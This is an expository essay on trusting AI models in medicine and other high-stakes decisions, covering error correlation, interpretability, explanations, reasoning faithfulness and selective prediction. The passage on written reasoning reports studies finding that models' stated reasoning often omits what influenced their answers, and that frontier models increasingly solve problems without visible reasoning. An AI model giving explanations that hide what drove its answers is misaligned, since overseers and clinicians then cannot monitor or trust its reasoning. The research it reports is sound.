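If two models each accept 20% of false claims (an invented figure), lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity, found that the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with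 another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A doctor may be a better check on a model than a second model is. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the doctors' errors. They also caution that some cases are hard for both doctors and models, and that this overlap varies from place to place.

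### Counting the experts' catastrophes too

Hospitals rarely review cases that seemed to go well, so usually nobody knows how often experts make catastrophic errors, a rate that the worked example at the start treats as known. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed. After two rounds of human review, the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, including six collapsed lungs. That is 0.14% of the X-rays, excluding anything that both the radiologist and the software missed. Most of the 35 were lung nodules and probably not catastrophes, but few of them would have been counted as errors without the second reading.

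Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. Refusing a better model therefore also leads to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors make catastrophic errors in 0.05% of cases and a model would make them in 0.02%. A health system with a million cases a year would have 300 avoidable catastrophes for each year it delayed adopting the model. Littlewood and Strigini, despite their doubts about testing, accepted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgery is itself quite prone to failure.

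Weighting errors by severity doesn't always favour doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and most of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing, which is a low bar, could have caused severe harm in 37%. The 101 generalist physicians who worked through the cases scored below the leading models on a measure that penalised severe errors more heavily, even with AI help. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, raters judged that the clinicians' answers could do more harm than the models'. Both studies assessed written plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

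A fair comparison would give the model and the doctors the same consecutive cases, plus extra cases of known dangerous conditions. Reviewers would grade each error by severity without knowing which answers were the model's, using an answer key based on what later happened to the patient. The hospital would decide how much weight to give each grade before seeing the results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues for comparing the model alone, people alone, and people with the model. Testing people with the model matters because they may catch a dangerous error or adopt it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses to clinicians in African primary care, and judged that the clinicians had adopted 67 of them at least in part.

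Detecting the gap in the worked example, 0.3% against 0.05%, would take roughly 4,500 cases, and smaller gaps would take many more. A hospital that can't collect that many still has to choose, and it should allow for uncertainty in the experts' error rate as well as the model's. By the rule of three, a doctor with no known catastrophe in 2,000 carefully reviewed cases has shown only that their catastrophe rate is below 0.15%, which is three times the rate assumed for the experts in the example.

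## Reasoning that the user cannot check

Doctors can't check the reasoning behind many models' verdicts. A hospital with too few cases to count such a model's catastrophic errors therefore can't rely on these checks to catch them one at a time. A deep neural network, for example, turns an X-ray into a probability through millions of small calculations, and reading them wouldn't tell a radiologist why the answer was 80% instead of 20%. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is a reason not to follow a model that has tested well.

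### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can be enough to justify relying on a model whose reasoning the user cannot check. According to Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022), London thinks that treatments with unknown mechanisms are the rule in medicine. For a long time doctors prescribed aspirin with only a rudimentary idea of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium that way, because patients get better. Plausible explanations have also sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

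The comparison with drugs also shows how much testing the argument requires. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas most studies that compare models with doctors only check answers against a key. Unlike a drug, a model can also fail because a hospital bought a new scanner. So the argument applies to a model only for the tasks and settings in which someone has validated it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view under the name computational reliabilism. They hold that doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

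- verification and validation, which compare the output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model, for example of a poor simplification;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

Doctors can have all of this evidence without seeing how the algorithm works. Durán and Jongsma add that explanation software doesn't solve this problem, because it is usually opaque too. If a second program draws a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor still needs some reason to believe that the heatmap represents the first program correctly. This is a good objection to explanations that developers add afterwards, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary at one point, although they present their theory as one that doesn't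 require it.

They concede that reliability varies between institutions, giving the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. They also concede that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. If an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which of them is right.

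### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumption that opacity buys accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

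- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Shorter forms are also less likely to contain typing mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can easily see that the short list ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

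When Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that some decisions might require a black box, though Rudin hasn't found one that does. The claim is strongest for structured data, such as a table of incomes and debts. A model like o1 reads free text from emergency records, which nothing resembling the three rules could do.

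Rudin and London disagree less than they appear to. Rudin suggests banning a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well, so the ban would not reduce accuracy. London's argument concerns cases where insisting on a simpler model would mean more wrong diagnoses. To find out which case applies to a particular decision, someone has to build the best interpretable model they can and compare its accuracy with the black box's. Rudin's milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

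### Knowing when to disagree

Another objection to opacity is that it makes a model's advice hard for doctors to use. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, a paper on how physicians use algorithms, points out that a model can outperform physicians only by disagreeing with them, and that physicians don't know how to use advice that conflicts with what they believe. If a colleague disagrees, the doctor can ask why, and may learn that the colleague overlooked a test result or noticed something the doctor missed. With an opaque model, the doctor can examine only its average accuracy and perhaps a confidence score, which may be too high.

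Fear of blame gives doctors another reason to defer, even when they have good grounds not to. A doctor who overrides an accurate model and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, while one who follows it can point to its score. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) treats opacity as a problem only insofar as it undermines particular purposes, such as good joint decisions by clinicians and machines.

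This means that a less accurate model could lead to better decisions if doctors can tell when it is wrong. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the model is right in a share *a* of cases. After reading its explanation, the doctor overturns a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *w* of its right ones. Then:

final accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − wa

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opaque model is right 92% of the time and doctors always follow it. An interpretable model is right 90% of the time, and doctors overturn 40% of its errors and 1% of its correct answers. The final accuracy with the interpretable model is 90 + 4 − 0.9, or 93.1%, so the less accurate model is the better choice. But if the doctors overturn 5% of its correct answers, the final accuracy is only 89.5%, which is worse than always following either model.

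Explanations therefore make doctors more accurate than simply following the model only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). This threshold rises with the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, doctors must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 98% of the time, more than 49 times as likely.

People expect an explanation to help catch errors, reveal when a case is outside the model's competence, and justify the decision to the person it affects. An explanation can do one of these well and be useless for the others.

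### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They did two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. For example, one model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

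About half of the participants, chosen at random, also got heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may give some protection, but even 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were alone. The clues to the bias were obvious. For the model that used age, the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

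Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that such methods, which explain individual predictions, can't reassure a doctor that a particular decision is right. They recommended thorough validation instead. One problem is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them. Rudin gives the example of a picture of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

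Jabbour and colleagues' results aren't evidence against Rudin's proposal, because their heatmaps came from the kind of method that Rudin rejects and the study didn't include a model that clinicians could read directly.

Other studies also suggest that heatmaps add little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

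Some studies find that explanations help. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, however, all of the advice was correct, so explanations that only made people more compliant would have appeared to help. A better test mixes correct and incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites one such study of clinicians in which explanations improved overall performance, but the review also links over-reliance to very reassuring explanations and to time pressure. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

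Requiring people to form their own judgement before they see a model's advice may help more than giving them explanations. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to do this.

### Finding the limits of a model

Readable models have a better record of showing where a model shouldn't be used. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have discharged people who needed that care. Doctors who can read a model can notice and remove a rule like this.

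One could reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. Testing the model on the actual decision might also have exposed the problem, but it would have meant withholding intensive care from some patients with asthma, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

The asthma rule and COMPAS's omission of the current crime are each flaws in a whole model, so experts need to find them only once, before anyone relies on the model. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians the much harder task of spotting a flaw from one prediction at a time. Chapagai and colleagues' tests at new hospitals suggest that heatmaps are also unreliable as a warning that a model is being used on cases it handles poorly.

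### Reasons owed to the patient

Even a perfectly accurate model might leave a patient without an adequate answer to "why?" Funer gives the example of someone deciding on a COVID vaccine who has heard about rare side effects. A probability may satisfy some people, but others want to know where it comes from and whether it applies to them. Funer argues that a physician's advice is legitimate only if the physician could give such reasons when asked. He accepts that accuracy is often enough, but thinks transparency is crucial for some decisions, and perhaps for most. Bjerring and Busch describe a similar conflict in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*: if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have some obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems, even though they may be unable to explain them to the patient.

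Durán and Jongsma reply that patients need an explanation of their treatment options and the risks, which a doctor can give without understanding the algorithm. Doctors already do this with MRI scanners. This is convincing for a patient choosing between treatments, but less so for a loan applicant rejected by a model, who wants to know what counted against them. Some laws give applicants a right to reasons. An explanation that doesn't match what the model computed would be worse than none here, since the applicant might spend a year paying off a debt that made no difference to the decision.

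Human experts are often opaque too, but *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) points out that a doctor can question a colleague and hold them accountable.

### Models that write out their reasoning

A doctor can also ask a language model to explain its verdict, and will get a fluent answer. The answer explains the verdict only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model there. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful. For example, o1-preview earned near-perfect marks for its written reasoning, but those marks don't show whether that reasoning produced its diagnoses.

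In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, but in most such cases the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

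The emergency records from Boston included a presumptive diagnosis from triage. If a model adopted that diagnosis but justified it entirely from blood results, the doctor would think two independent sources agreed when there was only one.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful as an argument. If the model's text mentions a high potassium level, the doctor can check it against the record, however the model actually reached its answer. But this catches only mistakes that appear in the text, and a well-written case for the wrong diagnosis may persuade people who would have questioned the diagnosis if it came without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) calls it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, although none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

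### What a proof has that a diagnosis lacks

In mathematics, a model's answer can be checked without knowing how the model reached it. Each step of a proof written for the proof checker Lean must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a program checks every step. If the proof passes, the theorem holds, regardless of who or what wrote it. A reader still has to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean.

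On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project (November 2026), about 45% came with Lean code, which a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error. Without the code, a reader has to know the subject to find the error, but can find it because the whole argument is on the page. Neither check depends on the model's track record or on the faithfulness of its other written reasoning.

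A doctor cannot fully check a diagnosis when it is made, because the information available then doesn't logically imply the answer. Two patients with identical records may have different diseases, and two loan applicants with identical finances may differ in whether they repay. The only complete check is what happens later. A missed cancer may take a year or more to appear and a default may take several, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Even a known outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right. If a model gives a borrower a 10% risk of default and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been correct. Checking such forecasts requires comparing many of them with what happened, so the evidence is again the model's track record.

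Some diagnoses are easier to check. If a model suggests an infection that a blood culture can confirm, the doctor needs to trust the model only enough to order the test. If the model clears a patient, the doctor can't confirm this the same way, because no single test covers everything the model might have missed.

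## Models that decline to answer: the theory of selective prediction

Doctors who can't check each of a model's verdicts can still have it answer only the cases it is likely to get right and abstain on the rest. The theory of this approach, called selective prediction, began in 1957 with C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise written characters.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs d. If the model's preferred answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. This is no more than the cost of abstaining when:

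p ≥ 1 − d

If handing a case to a person is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Above that threshold, the exact probability doesn't matter. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining is never the better choice if it is at least half as bad as a mistake.

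Many hospitals couldn't assign a penalty to abstaining, but they know how many scans their radiologists can read in a day, so they could limit the share of cases the model declines. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper also solved this version of the problem. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy is to answer the cases with the lowest expected loss, and that only the cutoff depends on whether the hospital penalizes abstention, caps the error rate or fixes the share of cases to answer.

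Expected loss can also account for some errors being worse than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a cancer is 500 times as bad as using a human reading. If a woman has probability p of cancer, clearing her without a human reading has an expected loss of 500p, while a reading has a loss of 1. The model should therefore clear her only if p is below 1/500, or 0.2%. A 99% probability that she doesn't have cancer is too low, because the threshold is 99.8%. If 0.6% of the women screened have cancer, her risk has to be less than a third of the average.

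If a needless recall is as bad as 20 readings, the model may recall a woman on its own only when 20 × (1 − p) is below 1, so p must be above 95%. Women with p between 0.2% and 95% go to a radiologist. This assumes the radiologist never misses a cancer. If radiologists find only 80% of cancers, a reading prevents less harm, and the limit for clearing a woman rises to 0.25%.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate a model's error rate from how often it abstains at each threshold. Suppose a hospital lowers the required confidence from 95% to 94%, and the model answers 1,000 more cases. Each of those answers has a 5% to 6% chance of being wrong, so the hospital should expect 50 to 60 more errors. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the expected total without an answer key.

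*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are misestimated, and proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the next example, a model has a 6% error rate on 1,000 cases, which the testers have sorted by the model's confidence.

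| Confidence (invented numbers) | Cases | Errors | Error rate in this group | Coverage down to here | Selective risk down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 40% | 0.5% |
| High | 300 | 6 | 2% | 70% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 10% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Low | 100 | 32 | 32% | 100% | 6.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Choosing a point on it by selective risk alone can be a mistake. Suppose an abstention is 5% as bad as an error. Raising coverage from 70% to 90% by letting the model answer the medium group adds 20 errors and saves 200 human readings, which are worth only 10 errors. By Chow's rule the model should therefore stop at 70%, even though the selective risk at 90% coverage is 3.1%, which is below 5%.

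If the model's confidence ranked the cases perfectly, all 60 errors would come last, and the model could answer 94% of cases without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. At 90% coverage, the gap in the example is 3.1 percentage points. Better confidence scores can close only part of it, because some cases would remain uncertain even if the available information were used perfectly.

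In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked whether a model could answer a useful share of cases and never be wrong. They assumed that one of the rules the model can learn always gives the right answer. The model keeps every rule that fits all its training cases, and answers only when all these rules agree. Because the rule that is always right is one of them, a unanimous answer must be right.

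Suppose people have a disease exactly when some blood level exceeds an unknown cutoff (again with invented numbers). In the training data, the highest level in a healthy person is 4.1 and the lowest in a sick person is 4.6. The cutoff could be anywhere between these values, so the model answers for everyone outside that range and abstains for anyone inside it. More data would narrow the range.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this strategy answers as many cases as possible without ever erring. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the upper bound on the share of cases it declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. With infinitely many candidates, it may have to decline every case, even when the candidates are as simple as straight boundaries between two classes. In medicine the starting assumption usually fails too, since two patients with identical records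 can have different diseases, so a hospital can realistically ask for a low error rate but not for zero.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to get such a guarantee for a network that someone has already trained. The user chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, called δ. The procedure then has five steps:

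1. Run the network on a fresh set of labelled cases and sort them by its confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this rate is below the target, lower the threshold so that the network answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat with half of the remaining range until one threshold is left.

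For step 3, suppose the network answered n cases and got k wrong. The upper limit b is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases equals the allowed failure probability, δ. If k is zero, this becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which gives the rule of three when δ is 5%. Because one of several thresholds might pass by luck, Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of thresholds tried, about 15 for 25,000 cases.

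Their best-known result is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They report a 2% error rate, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five choices. When only the first choice counted, coverage at the same 2% target fell to 26%. A model used in place of a doctor's judgment would have to meet the stricter standard.

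The published guarantee also seems slightly too strong. The reported rates work out to roughly 270 errors in 14,800 answered images, and the formula then gives an upper limit of about 2.3%, not 2%. The error rate on separate test images was 1.9%, so the threshold worked in practice.

### Conformal prediction

A model can give a list of possible answers to a hard case instead of declining it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, makes the list long enough to include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

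In a simple version, a hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each one, it records a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the hospital lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20% for a new patient. If the model's probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%, the list contains the first two diagnoses.

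The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank in any of the 100 places. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and in that case the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor and its probabilities are wrong, though a poor model produces longer lists.

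The 90% is an average over all patients and, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses, over possible sets of past patients. A hospital might treat a list with one entry as an answer and a longer list as an abstention, but the 90% doesn't apply to the single answers alone. If half the patients get a list with one diagnosis, all the misses could be among them, in which case one in five of those diagnoses would be wrong.

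Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. One of their examples is a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, where the loss is the share of a polyp's area that it misses. The user picks the least cautious setting that satisfies:

(n × average loss on the n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Here B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new case's unknown loss. With 1,000 past images, a target of 10% and B equal to 1, the average loss on the past images has to be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on new images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A hospital calibrates only once, so its average loss could easily end up somewhat above 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stricter because it limits the chance that the hospital's own threshold gives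 an average loss above the target.

The method also needs a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, but selective risk can rise. If a model makes 2 errors in 100 answers and a higher threshold removes 20 correct ones, its selective risk goes from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount for losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for them. The risk may exceed the target, but only by a limited amount that shrinks as the number of past cases grows.

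### Why there is no promise to one patient

A patient wants to know whether the model is reliable for people like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and the ranges are right 95% of the time on average. They could have that average and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

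Without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better. If patients differ in continuous measurements, no past patient is exactly like the new one, so the data cannot rule out that this patient is an exception. A method guaranteed to be right 95% of the time for each individual would have to give infinitely wide ranges. Barber and colleagues show that even for a weaker guarantee, 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, a method can do essentially no better than to use ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Guarantees for a limited list of groups, such as patients with similar measurements, are more practical.

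Exchangeability can also fail, for example when a hospital changes its scanner after choosing the cutoff. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that a version of conformal prediction that weights past cases loses only a little coverage when the violation is mild. The hospital would still have to find out whether the violation caused by its new scanner is mild.

### Certified dismissal of mammograms

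Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, apply these ideas to breast screening. Their model dismisses mammograms whose risk scores fall below a threshold, and radiologists read only the rest. Most methods choose this threshold after training, but TRUST recalculates a provisional one before each pass through the training data and penalises the model for every image of a cancer that scores below or just above it.

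After training, Shafie and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to pick a final threshold that kept at least 98% of the cancers, and tested it on the rest. They calculated an upper limit on the share of dismissed women who had cancer, using the exact formula that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, but with 99% confidence.

| Test | Cases | Dismissed | Upper limit on cancer among the dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
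| Newfoundland and Labrador | 4,797 | 19.7% | 0.70% |
| RSNA collection | 9,530 | 14.3% | 1.06% |
| Trained on RSNA, tested on Newfoundland and Labrador | 4,797 | 13.0% | 1.06% |

None of these limits meets the 0.2% standard from the earlier example. The Newfoundland figures imply that one of about 947 dismissed women had cancer. That is 0.1%, but the true rate could be several times higher because the estimate rests on a single case. The hospital would need about 3,300 dismissed cases, with still only one cancer among them, to bring the upper limit down to 0.2%.

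However, these test sets contain far more cancer than ordinary screening does. In the RSNA test, 4.1% of the women had cancer, and the figures imply that the model dismissed 6 of 389 women with cancer and 1,358 of 9,141 without it. If it dismissed the same shares where only 0.6% of women have cancer, about 0.06% of the dismissed women would have cancer, with an upper limit of roughly 0.15%. That would meet the standard if only the prevalence changed. But 0.15% is an average over the dismissed women, and Chow's rule applies to each woman's own risk. The dismissed group could include some women with a risk of 1%, whom the model should have left to a radiologist.

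The certificate also doesn't describe a product a hospital could install, since the first two rows pool the predictions of five models, each trained on a different part of the data. In Newfoundland, the part used to choose the threshold contained only 30 cancers, so "at least 98%" meant missing none, and one unusual case could have moved the threshold. Shafie and colleagues say the certificate doesn't guarantee future clinical safety. The evidence is stronger for their finding that updating the threshold during training helps. With a fixed threshold, the model dismissed 15.5% of the Newfoundland cases and 9.9% of the RSNA cases.

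### Confident errors

Selective prediction removes errors that a model makes with low confidence. It doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, which may happen when it relies on a shortcut. For example, the X-ray model that detects chest drains could predict with high confidence that a patient without one is healthy.

Recalibrating the model usually doesn't fix this. Standard methods rescale the confidence scores but keep their order, and the order decides which cases the model answers at a given coverage. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to answer. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that can reorder the cases, for example by using more of the model's internal features, improved results meaningfully. Calibration is still necessary for Chow's rule, which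 compares a probability with a cost.

Confidence scores also become less reliable under distribution shift. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data didn't carry over to shifted data, and averaging several separately trained networks worked best under shift. Rabanser and Papernot likewise treat shift as a separate source of loss that better calibration on the original data won't remove. This is a problem for hospitals, which would most like a model to abstain on unfamiliar cases. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, a threshold that kept errors to a guaranteed 2% on the old one no longer comes with any guarantee.

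### Wider gaps between groups

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while raising it for a minority, as in this example.

| Invented numbers | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors with no abstention | 54 (6%) | 20 (20%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Cases answered with abstention | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Errors on answered cases | 10 (1.4%) | 14 (23%) | 24 (3%) |

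Abstention removes 44 of the model's 54 errors on the majority, because the model made most of them with low confidence. It removes only 6 of the 20 errors on the minority, most of which were made with high confidence, and it also removes 34 correct answers there.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one of their datasets, of chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs tended to appear alongside medical devices, so a model could use the devices as a shortcut. Abstention often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and sometimes reduced accuracy for the group where it was already lowest. The problem largely disappeared in models trained to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Since abstention does not by itself benefit all groups equally, a hospital should compare accuracy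 across groups at the threshold it plans to use.

### Scores that pick the wrong model

Researchers often rank models by the average height of their risk–coverage curves. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier work showing that this kind of summary favours models that are accurate when they answer everything.

Suppose one model is wrong 2% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Its selective risk is 2% at every coverage. Another model is wrong 20% of the time but always has more confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so it can answer 80% of cases without error. Its selective risk averages 2.1% across all coverages, so the first model scores slightly better on that average. But a hospital that needs an error rate below 1% couldn't use the first model at all, while it could let the second handle most of its cases.

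The AUC can also be misleading. On the RSNA data, the TRUST model had the lowest AUC (0.714) of the five versions that Shafie and colleagues compared, but it dismissed the most mammograms at the required sensitivity. For a hospital with a fixed limit on errors, the most useful figure is the coverage a model reaches within that limit.

### Language models that guess

Most tests for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore adds a tenth of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring keeps models guessing, because developers train and select them to do well on such tests. The Bond score in the Boston emergency study has the same weakness, since wrong diagnoses on a list don't lower the score.

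Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the question and giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t. Answering only when p is above t is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

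Better scoring wouldn't be enough if models can't recognise which questions to decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested language models on questions without a good answer, including ones that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them worse. This weakness matters in a clinic because doctors' questions often leave out important information.

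The length of a model's reasoning may partly indicate how uncertain the model is. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, gave 500 hard mathematics questions to three reasoning models and passed the questions with the longest reasoning to a hypothetical human expert. Giving the expert 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3's error rate from about 3% to 1% on the rest, a difference of only nine or ten questions. The same method brought no gain for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson also assumed that the expert always answers correctly, although the expert receives the hardest questions.

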